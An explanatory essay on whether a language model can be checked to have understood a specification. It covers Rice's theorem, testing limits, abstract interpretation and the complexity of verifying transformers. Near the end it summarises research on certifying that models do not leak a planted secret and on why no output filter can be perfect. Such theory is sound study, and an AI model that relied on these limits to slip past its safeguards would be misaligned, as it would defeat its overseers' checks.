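# Checking whether a language model has understood a specification: why no general procedure exists and what can be checked instead

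## What does it mean for a language model to understand a specification?

A specification is a statement of what a program should do. Human programmers have long worked from specifications in ordinary language. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now do the same. Coding agents built on these models write, run and test whole features, and users often accept the result with little or no review. Sometimes the program is wrong because the model made a coding mistake, and sometimes because it misunderstood the request. A misunderstanding is harder to notice because the code may run without errors and do something sensible, but different from what the user asked for.

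*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list [1,2,3,2,4], one user wants to keep one copy of each number and expects [1,2,3,4]. Another wants to remove every number that occurs more than once and expects [1,3,4]. A typical language model answers with one line of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number. This is correct only for the first user, and the wording of the request doesn't show which user wrote it.

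The intent is what the person who wrote the specification wanted, whether or not the text says it. A reading is one definite interpretation of the specification, which fixes the acceptable outputs for every input. A misreading is a reading that departs from the intent. "Keep one copy of each number" is not yet a reading, because it leaves open which copy to keep. Given [1,2,3,2,4], keeping the first 2 gives [1,2,3,4], keeping the last gives [1,3,2,4], and a user who does not care about order would accept either.

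A model that writes keep-one code for the drop-all user has read the English correctly but misjudged what that user wanted. A human developer would ask, or would know enough about the project to guess. Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately judge whether a statement of the intent is correct. Comparing the model with the text alone therefore can't establish correct understanding, and any check also needs information about the user's intent.

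One way to bring it in is a formal specification, which is written in a logical or programming language and is precise enough for a machine to check code against it. Lahiri writes one for the drop-all user as two Python assertions. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must appear in the result. The output [1,2,3,4] fails because 2 occurs twice in the input, and [1,3,4] passes. But [1,1,3,4] also passes, even though it repeats a number that the input does not. The assertions distinguish between the two users, but they are too weak, meaning that they accept some wrong programs. A formal specification can also be too strong and reject correct programs, so being precise does not guarantee that it matches the intent.

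### Three senses of "the model understood"

Suppose the drop-all user made the request. Someone who says that the model understood it may mean one of three things. Behavioural understanding means that the model writes code that gives an acceptable output for every list under the drop-all reading. Stated understanding means that the model can state that reading and explain it, for instance by saying in advance what should happen to [2,2,2]. Internal understanding means that something in the network's processing represents the drop-all reading.

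Internal understanding needs the most explaining because engineers often call any pattern of activity in a network a "representation", while philosophers require more. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give two conditions. The pattern must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information in what it does next. Here, the activity would have to differ according to how the model interprets the specification, and changing that activity would have to change the code the model writes. They add that a genuine representation can be mistaken, so we also need some account of what the pattern is supposed to track.

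A model can easily understand a specification in one of the three senses but not in the others. It might explain the drop-all reading correctly and then write the familiar keep-one line. *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes a gap of this kind in ChatGPT, between the understanding that the model writes out and the one implicit in its code. The paper attributes the gap to a difference in ability, since explaining a specification relies on reasoning and coding relies on translating a description into a program. A model can also write correct drop-all code and then, when the user asks what the code does, say that it keeps one copy of everything.

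Behaviour can also fit a specification on some inputs and not on others. For example, a program might go through the list and add each number to the result if it is not there yet, but remove it if it is. On [1,2,3,2,4] this gives [1,3,4], as the drop-all user expects. On [2,2,2] it adds 2, removes it and adds it again, so it returns [2] instead of the empty list. Lists without repeats don't help to tell the readings apart, because both leave such lists unchanged.

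Internal states and behaviour can also diverge. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. The paper also cites a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, even though the street map researchers reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets.

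### A lookup table that answers correctly

The behavioural sense of understanding does not rule out a lookup table. There are 111,111 lists of at most five digits, counting the empty one, and a programmer could write down the correct drop-all answer for each. The table would then be right on every input in that range, but few people would say that it understood the request.

The philosopher Ned Block builds a general argument on this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He asks the reader to imagine programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly, a list that is enormous but finite. When a questioner types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the questioner replies with C, the machine looks for conversations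 that begin with A, B, C, and so on. The machine responds sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and attributes the intelligence it shows to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. On the rough assumption of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences an hour, Block estimates that the list would need 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the argument targets a definition of intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. The argument also doesn't require machines to work as people do. Block would count Martians with quite different mental machinery as intelligent, and rules out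 only certain ways of producing the behaviour. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings.

The duplicates table gives Ben-Yami some support because a list of six digits is enough to expose it. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about falling objects. One of their imaginary systems looks up distances in a table of measurements and scores 83% on a test. Another computes them from the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and scores 76%. A scientist who thinks test performance constitutes understanding will favour the table, while one who thinks it is only evidence of understanding may favour the formula. But only the formula works for times missing from the table, so even a purely behavioural account can prefer the formula if it counts new cases.

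This defence is weaker for a system that writes programs, because the table needs only one row, which pairs the request with a correct drop-all function. That function works on lists of every length, so the system fully meets the behavioural standard for this specification by retrieval. Testing the function on more lists would not reveal this, but a different request would, such as one to drop only the numbers that occur three times or more. Correct code for one specification is therefore weak evidence of how the system will handle similar ones.

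Language models are not literally lookup tables. Millière and Buckner point out that the models produce text that is not in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. But a model may still succeed on tasks close to its training examples and fail when the phrasing or structure changes.

### Philosophical positions

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the behavioural sense of understanding is the only one worth having. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, follow the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our conception of a thing consists entirely of our conception of its practical effects. On this view, two systems that answer questions equally well understand equally well, and looking inside them adds nothing. They define understanding a subject as having a high average score over its questions and a negligible rate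 of ridiculous answers, and propose estimating both by random sampling. They judged that the language models of 2024 failed this standard on any demanding subject. Because the standard allows ordinary errors, a model could understand list processing by this definition and still misread a particular user's request. The definition therefore fits whole subjects better than single specifications.

Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, contrast pragmatism with internalism and referentialism. Internalism takes understanding to be the retrieval of the right internal structures in response to language. Referentialism takes it to be, roughly, knowing what it would take for sentences to be true. A close counterpart in programming is knowing which outputs would satisfy a request. According to Leyton-Brown and Shoham, Potts and colleagues find behavioural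 tests fallible and easy to game, and regard the other two approaches as more definitive. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reply that neither of those two is defined well enough to apply. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, argues that reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding and that internal representations are sufficient.

In the Luohan Academy interview *Chris Potts*, Potts sees growing evidence that models' internal representations map words to concepts as people recognise them, and calls this the road to true understanding. Potts expects this to make models behave more systematically, but not necessarily to make them more trustworthy.

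A third group denies that a system can get meaning from text. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a book of instructions for answering Chinese messages. The person could give perfect replies without understanding any of them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning depends on things outside the text, above all on what speakers intend to communicate.

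Millière and Buckner survey several replies from defenders of the models. A model's words may refer to things because the model learned them from text written by people who used them to refer. Or meaning may lie largely in the relations between concepts, and text contains a lot of information about those relations. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, argues that if models by definition cannot understand, then any comprehension test a model passes must be a bad test, including tests that people now accept as measures of human understanding.

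For someone who needs working code, the dispute matters less than it may seem. The drop-all user wants [1,3,4] and will be content with a program that always returns that kind of answer, whatever happened inside the model. Stated and internal understanding are still useful as evidence, because nobody can run a program on every list. A model's statements or activations might give grounds for trusting the program on the lists nobody tested.

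### Sound checks, complete checks and decision procedures

A check examines a model or a program and either gives it a pass or does not. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The check gives a pass | The check withholds a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model or program is right | Correct verdict | Error that a complete check never makes |
| The model or program is wrong | Error that a sound check never makes | Correct verdict |

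If the user wants the remaining numbers in their original order, the check that runs a program on [1,2,3,2,4] and passes it if the result is [1,3,4] is complete, because every correct drop-all program passes. It is not sound, because the incorrect program that puts numbers in and takes them out again also passes. A check that passes only code identical, character for character, to one program known to be correct is sound but not complete, because it rejects every other correct program. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that passes nothing is sound and a check that passes everything is complete.

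Lahiri uses the same two words differently, calling a formal specification sound if it is not too strong and complete if it is not too weak.

A decision procedure is a sound and complete method that always terminates, so it gives the correct yes or no answer in every case. A method that searches for a proof of correctness may not qualify, because it may search forever when no proof exists. Tian and colleagues write that "there does not exist a decision procedure" for checking whether a model correctly understands a specification. They argue that semantic analysis is generally undecidable, which means that no decision procedure covers all cases, and that the uninterpretable nature of language models makes the problem harder. They instead run the model's code on test cases.

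The claim does not specify a sense of understanding, and it could be true in one sense and false in another. It also assumes that models sometimes understand. If Searle were right that they never do, a simple procedure that always answered "no" would be a correct decision procedure.

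## What does Rice's theorem say about checking programs?

The claim that semantic analysis is undecidable rests on results about ordinary programs, proved long before language models existed. The most basic result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The answer is obvious for many programs, but no decision procedure is correct for every program and input.

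The proof goes back to work by Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose a procedure H could decide whether any program stops on a given input. A programmer could then use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program as input. D uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text, then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H's answer is that it will stop, and stops if H's answer is that it will loop forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it is not a decision procedure.

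Rice's theorem, from *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), extends this result beyond halting to show that every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, with running forever counted as giving no output. "Returns the list without duplicates" is a behavioural property, but "contains a loop" is not, because two programs can give identical outputs even if only one of them contains a loop. Rice's original version is about the set of numbers that a program produces, while textbooks now usually state the theorem for the whole relation between inputs and outputs.

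### The proof

The proof shows that anyone who could decide such a property could also solve the halting problem. One example is the property "returns the list without duplicates", here meaning that for every list of integers, the program stops and returns one copy of each number, in order of first appearance. The one-line Python program `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` has this property. A program that runs forever on every input lacks the property because it never returns anything.

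Suppose that someone had a checker that always stops and correctly reports whether a program has the property. Someone else wants to know whether a program M stops on an input w, and writes this:

```python
def t(numbers):
    run(M, w)        # ignore the result
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

`t` first runs M on w, whatever list it receives. If M stops, `t` reaches its last line and removes the duplicates correctly. If M never stops, `t` never reaches that line and returns nothing for any list. So `t` has the property exactly when M stops on w, and the checker could determine whether M stops from the text of `t`, without anyone running it. M and w can be any program and any input, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

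The same argument works for properties that don't involve duplicates, if the last line computes some function g that has the property. The argument assumes that the program that never stops lacks the property. Some properties, such as "never returns an empty list", are true of that program because it never returns anything. For these, the argument applies to the opposite property, and swapping the answers of a checker for one property gives a checker for the other.

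For example, suppose M goes through the even numbers greater than 2 and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. Then `t` removes duplicates correctly if and only if Goldbach was wrong, so a checker for this beginner's programming exercise would also have to settle his conjecture.

### What the theorem rules out

Rice's theorem shows that, for a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, no check that always terminates is both sound and complete. A sound check that always terminates must therefore fail to pass some correct programs. The theorem does not rule out sound checks, since a check that passes nothing is sound.

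A sound check that always terminates must miss infinitely many correct programs. If it missed only ten, a programmer could add those ten to a list of programs to pass, and the result would be a decision procedure, which Rice's theorem rules out. For the same reason, a complete check that always terminates must pass infinitely many wrong programs. There is also no best sound check, because a programmer can always extend one by listing another correct program that it misses.

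The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory can be in only finitely many states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, one can therefore tell whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. This is rarely practical, because even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Whether the theorem applies to language models, which have a fixed size, is a separate question.

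### Why refuting is easier than confirming

Suppose that a program always stops and that a second program can check each of its outputs. For removing duplicates, the second program would check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each once, in order of first appearance. A tester can then try lists of integers in an order that eventually reaches every list, starting with lists of at most one number between -1 and 1, then lists of at most two numbers between -2 and 2, and so on. If the program has an error, the search will find it, although it may take a very long time. If the program is correct, the search never ends, because infinitely many lists remain untried after any number of correct outputs.

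A cleverer method than trying lists one by one might seem able to confirm that there is no error. To see why no method can do this for every correct program, consider a variation on `t`, based on a construction that Calude, Jurgensen and Legg (2000), in *Solving Problems with Finite Test Sets*, use for statements about numbers:

```python
def u(numbers):
    if stops_within(M, w, len(numbers)):
        return [0, 0]        # always wrong
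    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

This program runs M on w for only as many steps as the list has numbers, so the program always stops. If M stops after exactly a million steps, `u` is right on every list of fewer than a million numbers and wrong on all the others. If M never stops, `u` is right on every list.

Suppose that some method eventually confirms every correct program, though it may run forever on incorrect ones. To find out whether M stops on w, someone could apply the method to `u` while running M on w. If M stops, the run will show it, and if M never stops, `u` is correct and the method will eventually confirm that. One of the two always finishes, which would again solve the halting problem. So no such method exists, even for programs that always stop and even with unlimited time.

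The same holds for mathematical proof. A computer can search for a proof of correctness by generating every possible proof in turn and checking it. If every correct program had a proof, this search would confirm all of them, which no procedure can do. So any proof system that proves only true statements, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some correct programs without a proof. Calude and colleagues point out more generally that a true mathematical statement may have no proof, although a counterexample is enough to refute a false one.

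Refuting is also harder if the program may run forever. A tester who has waited an hour for an output often can't tell whether the program is slow or stuck. The usual remedy is a time limit. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, a newsletter article for programmers, gives the example of whether a program finishes within ten steps on a given input. This question is decidable, because one can simulate ten steps and see whether the program has finished. Rice's theorem does not cover it, since two programs can give the same outputs in different numbers of steps.

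### Can a finite set of tests be enough?

Computer scientists argued about the value of testing well before they brought this theory into the debate. At a NATO conference on software engineering in Rome in 1969, Alan Perlis argued that a number of properly studied test cases would be enough, and that the problem was finding the right ones. Edsger Dijkstra answered that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

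Dijkstra (1970) gave a practical reason in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*: even for a simple program on the fastest machine, trying all inputs could take millions of years, and random tests would cover only a negligible fraction of them. For example, there are about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> lists of exactly three 32-bit integers, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

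Dijkstra's remark has exceptions, some of which he pointed out himself. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains, if a function has only finitely many possible inputs, testing them all proves it correct. A computer could test all 111,111 of Section 1's lists of at most five digits in very little time. Even when there are infinitely many inputs, tests establish that the program was right on the inputs tested.

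Perlis hoped that a few well-chosen tests could stand for all the others. Howden (1976) made this idea precise in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*. A set of test data is reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect, so a program that passes every test in a reliable set is correct. Howden proved that no mechanical strategy can produce reliable test data for all programs.

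A reliable test set nevertheless exists for every program. If the program is wrong, one input on which it fails is enough. If it is right, any set will do, even an empty one, because there is no error to find. Calude and colleagues prove the corresponding result for statements about numbers and stress that it has no practical use. To choose the right set, a tester would already have to know whether the program was correct, which is what the tests were supposed to establish.

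Lecture notes from the University of Rochester prove that no algorithm can produce an adequate test set for every program. Suppose that an algorithm called Test could. Someone could then write a program that is supposed to add 1 to a number, but that first runs Test on its own text, which a standard theorem guarantees it can obtain. If its input is in the resulting test set, the program gives the right answer, and otherwise it prints 0. The program passes every test that Test produces for it but fails on almost every other input, so the test set was not adequate.

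There is no general way to calculate, from a program's text, a length such that a program that is right on all lists up to that length must be right on every list. The program `u` shows why. Suppose a formula gave such a length L for `u`. Anyone could then run M on w for L steps. If M had not stopped by then, `u` would be right on all lists of up to L numbers and therefore on every list, which means that M would never stop. The formula would therefore solve the halting problem. Calude and colleagues show that a sufficient bound exists in principle, but that it involves the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

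These results assume that the program could be any program. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, a technical report from 1976, proves that finitely many tests are enough to establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set of programs. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of that set. For example, suppose a tester knows that a program keeps the first copy of each number, keeps the last copy, or drops every repeated number. A single test on [1,2,3,2,4] shows which one it is, because the three possible results are [1,2,3,4], [1,3,2,4] and [1,3,4]. But the tester must already know that the program is one of these three, because the tests can't show that.

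According to the survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), researchers responded to Howden's result by turning from theoretically ideal criteria for test sets to practical approximations.

### Proofs about particular programs and restricted languages

*What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* points out that, for many programs and for whole classes of them, it is possible to tell without running the program whether it will stop. Programmers often misread the halting problem as meaning that this is never possible. Undecidability means that telling takes effort and may not succeed. Rice likewise wrote that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

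Lecture notes from Iowa State University give an extreme example of this distinction. Whether one specific program that takes no input halts is decidable in the technical sense, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Only a question about infinitely many programs can be undecidable.

For a person with one program to check, a proof is more useful. Take a program that starts with an empty result and goes through a list, adding each number to the end of the result unless it is already there. Before the first step, the program has read nothing, so the empty result is correct. If the result is correct for the numbers read so far, it stays correct after the next step, whether the program skips a repeated number or adds a new one at the end. So the result is correct after every step, including the last.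 The proof covers every finite list because it uses the program's text as well as its outputs.

At the NATO conference, Tony Hoare suggested that tests could establish the base cases of such proofs and an inductive argument could cover the rest. Dijkstra concluded more broadly that as long as people treat a program as a black box, they can only test it, so they have to take its internal structure into account. Because an arbitrary finished program may require too much reasoning, he proposed that programmers write only programs they can reason about, and construct the proof along with the program.

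Restricting the programming language can also avoid the general problem, but some natural restrictions do not. If a language allowed only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin, every program in it would stop, so the halting problem would disappear. But whether a program removes duplicates correctly would still be undecidable, because `u` needs only loops of this kind. Rice had already shown that the difficulty remains even if we consider only functions that are always defined or, more narrowly, only the primitive recursive functions, which such loops can compute.

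Checking becomes possible under stronger restrictions. If a system has few enough states, a technique called model checking can explore all of them. Compilers for many languages also check types, which prevents certain errors by accepting only programs that follow particular rules. This check is quick and always finishes, but it may reject a harmless program, such as one that adds a number to a word in a line that never runs. Types can guarantee that a function returns a list of integers, but in most languages they can't express that the list has no duplicates.

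### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is a theory for checking programs in general-purpose languages by approximating what they do. Patrick Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* that some approximation is necessary because correctness is undecidable. He and Radhia Cousot developed the theory in the 1970s and published its best-known paper in 1977.

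*A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces the idea to a summer school in 1973. Dijkstra was proving programs correct there by inventing invariants, statements that hold whenever a program reaches a certain point. Radhia Cousot thought a computer could calculate the invariants instead, and proposed starting with intervals. Interval analysis records a lower and an upper bound on a variable's possible values, rather than following each value separately.

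Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and a program sets y = x + 1 and then divides by y. The analysis covers every possible value of x in one calculation, which shows that y is between 1 and 11. That range does not include 0, so the analysis certifies that the program never divides by zero here.

Now suppose that the program sets y = x - x + 1 instead. Then y is always 1, so the division is safe. But interval analysis treats the two occurrences of x as if they could have different values, so it calculates that x - x is between 0 - 10 = -10 and 10 - 0 = 10. Adding 1 puts y between -9 and 11. This range includes 0, so the tool warns of a possible division by zero. The range is correct because it contains the actual value of y, but it is too wide to certify the program.

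A programmer could make the tool simplify x - x to 0 before it starts. It would then certify this program, but Rice's theorem guarantees that other safe programs would still produce false warnings, as long as the tool remains sound and always finishes. A warning therefore means only that the tool could not certify the program, and someone has to investigate whether there is a real error.

Loops need a further approximation. Cousot gives the example of a variable i that starts at 1 and increases by 1 as long as it is less than some limit m. If m is 1,000, a simple analysis would calculate the intervals from 1 to 1, from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and so on, and in a program with no such limit it might never finish. The Cousots solved this with widening, which moves the upper end of an interval to the largest possible integer when that end keeps growing. The calculation then finishes quickly, but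 it shows only that i is at least 1,000 after the loop.

In this example the analysis can recover the lost precision with another pass, which the Cousots called narrowing. The loop continues only while i is less than 1,000, so i can't exceed 1,000 after the next increase. Since the loop ends only when i is at least 1,000, its final value must be exactly 1,000. This isn't always possible, and Cousot notes that by Rice's theorem the invariant may be imprecise, though it is always sound. Alternatives include restricting the analysis to finite cases and asking users to help find the invariants, but Cousot judges that these hardly scale to programs with tens of millions of lines.

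A certificate from such a tool covers only the property the tool analysed. The duplicates program that keeps one copy of each number contains no division, so a check for division by zero would certify it even if the user wanted to remove every number that appears more than once.

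## Does the theorem apply to language models?

Rice's theorem concerns the class of all programs, and language models are one particular kind of program. A question that is undecidable for programs in general can be decidable for a smaller class, as Section 2 showed with the halting problem. An argument that applies Rice's theorem to language models therefore has to show that the question remains undecidable for them.

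Tian and colleagues do not show this. Their argument is a few sentences long and appears in a discussion of their method's limits. They assume that semantic analysis is generally undecidable, and mention that many search methods in software engineering get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. Getting stuck in this way is different from undecidability. A search for the shortest route through thirty cities can get stuck, although the problem is decidable because there are only finitely many routes to compare.

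Their other premise is that language models are uninterpretable, meaning people can't explain how the numbers inside a model lead to its answers. This makes checking harder in practice. Section 2's proof that a program removes duplicates from every list, for example, depended on reading the program. But interpretability has little to do with decidability. A computer can run a small network on every possible input even if nobody understands the network. The programs `t` and `u` in Section 2 are easy to read, yet no procedure can decide, for every program of their form, whether it is correct.

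Tian and colleagues conclude that no decision procedure exists and that sound checks of a model's understanding are intractable. The claim about sound checks does not follow, because Rice's theorem rules out only checks that are both sound and complete. Interval analysis, for example, is a sound check that can run quickly even on large programs.

### A model as a finite function

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Its context window limits how many tokens it can process at once. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same while people use the model, and the computer stores every number with a fixed precision. If the computer always picks the highest-scoring token, the same prompt produces the same answer each time, and the model computes a function with finitely many possible inputs.

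If there are 100,000 possible tokens and a prompt has 1,000 positions, there are 100,000<sup>1000</sup>, or 10<sup>5000</sup>, possible prompts. In principle, a tester could run the model on all of them and record the answers in a table. Any property that a computer can compute from this table is decidable, such as whether some prompt leads to an empty answer. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about neural networks in general. If the inputs have L bits, there are 2<sup>L</sup> cases to check, so the question is decidable but intractable.

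Nobody could fill in the table for a language model. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, and if each had run a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered fewer than 10<sup>107</sup> prompts.

Most chat systems choose tokens partly at random, but the number of cases to check is still finite. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, treat the random choices as a finite string of bits that the model receives along with the prompt. A tester then has to determine how many of these strings lead to a bad answer and decide how many such strings are acceptable. Feng and Stiller also ran 48 fine-tuned cases on complete sets of prompts to find out whether the models would reveal a planted secret. In one case, the verdict depended on whether the computer processed the prompts one at a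 time or in batches, so even an exhaustive check holds only for a particular way of running the model.

The size of the table matters if understanding a request means responding correctly however the request is worded, or wherever it appears in a longer conversation. To find out only whether the model understood one exact prompt, a tester can run the model once and look at the program it writes. The hard part is then checking that program, which may have to be right for infinitely many lists.

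### How hard the finite problem is

A useful measure of a finite problem's difficulty is how quickly the time or memory needed to solve it grows with its size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. These problems form the class P. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Whether a network gives a wrong answer on any input is typically an NP question. One such input is enough evidence for a "yes", and a computer can check it quickly by running the network, though finding it may take much longer.

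A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem could be used to solve all of them in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this kind of question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even for simple properties (reported in Agarwal, *No Certificate for Alignment*, 2026). A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0, so it has two modes. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, which a computer can check quickly. But each additional unit doubles the number of combinations of modes. Some methods can skip many of these combinations, but no known method avoids exponential growth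 in every case.

Language models are more complicated than plain ReLU networks. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks with attention layers that combine information from different positions in the text. Feng and Stiller prove that it is also NP-complete to decide whether any prompt up to a given length leads a model to reveal a secret. Their proof constructs a model that reads the prompt as a choice of "true" or "false" for each variable in a logical formula, and prints the secret exactly when this choice makes the formula true. A quick way to tell whether the model ever prints the secret would therefore also be a quick way to tell whether the formula can be true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. The same argument would work with a wrong piece of code in place of the secret, as long as a computer can quickly recognise it.

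Certifying that no bad prompt exists is co-NP-complete. A single bad prompt disproves this claim, but no one knows a form of proof that is always short and quick to check when the claim is true. Exact certification can be even harder if the model chooses tokens at random and the user tolerates a small probability of failure, because the checker may also have to count random strings for every prompt. The difficulty also depends on the model's architecture. Feng and Stiller found a polynomial-time method for a restricted kind of model in which every layer except the last takes input from only a few neighbouring tokens. With two layers that take input from the whole text, certification can again be co-NP-complete, and large language models have many such layers.

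The problem gets harder if there is no limit on the length of the input. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) consider transformers that accept or reject a text. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, here the size of the transformer's description. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class and provably harder than anything in NP.

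The proof relies on small transformers being able to check very long texts. For example, one can build a transformer that accepts only texts that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a separator after each number. At each separator, an attention layer attends to the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by one. A transformer that checks N-digit numbers can be small, even though any text it accepts must contain all 2<sup>N</sup> of them. Bergsträßer and colleagues arrange such counters in rows and add conditions between the rows to construct transformers of moderate size whose shortest accepted text has at least 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10<sup>308</sup>.

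No such text fits into a context window. If a transformer with a window of 1,000 tokens accepts some prompt, a computer given that prompt can confirm this by running the transformer once. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is therefore in NP, provided the size of the window counts as part of the size of the problem. In theory this is much easier than EXPSPACE, but trying every prompt would still mean checking 10<sup>5000</sup> of them.

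The EXPSPACE result also assumes hard attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. Language models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions. At fixed precision, hard-attention transformers can recognise everything softmax transformers can, and sometimes more, so the hardness result doesn't automatically apply to softmax transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax transformers can describe such long texts.

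*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) determines exactly which languages fixed-precision softmax transformers can recognise without positional encodings. These transformers recognise the same languages as finite automata that never return to a state once they have left it. They can't in general tell whether brackets match, even when the nesting has a fixed maximum depth. For hard-attention transformers with the same limited power, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that checking whether one accepts at least one input is in NEXP, which is like NP except that the evidence for a yes answer may be exponentially long.

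*AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that such results describe the worst case and do not imply that every system or property is hard to check. Complexity classes measure how the difficulty grows over a family of models, and a particular model may have a structure that makes it easy to check. A network that ignores its input is an extreme example, because running it once reveals all of its behaviour.

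### Idealised transformers and agents

The finite-function argument assumes a limited context window and fixed precision. Theorists often drop one or both assumptions to study what transformers could do in principle. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that softmax transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a program can. Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its final answer and can read back, so the text can serve as working memory. If a computer can translate every program into a transformer that does the same thing, a decision procedure for the transformers' behaviour would also work for programs, but Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure for programs.

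Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, point out that most results of this kind, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, use a different transformer for each limit on input length. They prove that no single transformer with fixed precision is Turing-complete, even with chain of thought. Simple arithmetic is enough to show this, because the sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different answers. When a sum is long enough, rounding makes the numbers that encode positions repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero, so the transformer can't give every sum its own answer.

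This does not prove that questions about such a transformer are decidable when inputs can have any length. In Section 2, correctness remained undecidable even in languages that can't express every computation. Questions about a deployed model are decidable because its context window is limited.

Undecidability can return when the model becomes part of an agent, a system that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and a place to store information. Qiao and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine, an agent built from fixed-precision transformers, external memory and simple tools can carry out the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. In an agent, the transformers can supply the rules and the external memory can supply the tape.

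Melo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a model called in a loop. Even if each call is certain to finish, the loop may run forever. They suggest adding a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps, which makes the agent's properties decidable again.

Real agents have finite storage, so strictly speaking they are finite too. As with the programs in Section 2, this rarely helps in practice, because a one-terabyte disk can be in 2<sup>8,000,000,000,000</sup> different states.

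### The programs that models write

The strongest case for undecidability concerns the code itself. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study filters that inspect a model's outputs. A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable. A decision procedure for the set can serve as the filter. Conversely, someone with an exact filter could decide whether any text is forbidden by searching for a prompt and random choices that lead the model to produce it, then checking whether the filter blocks it.

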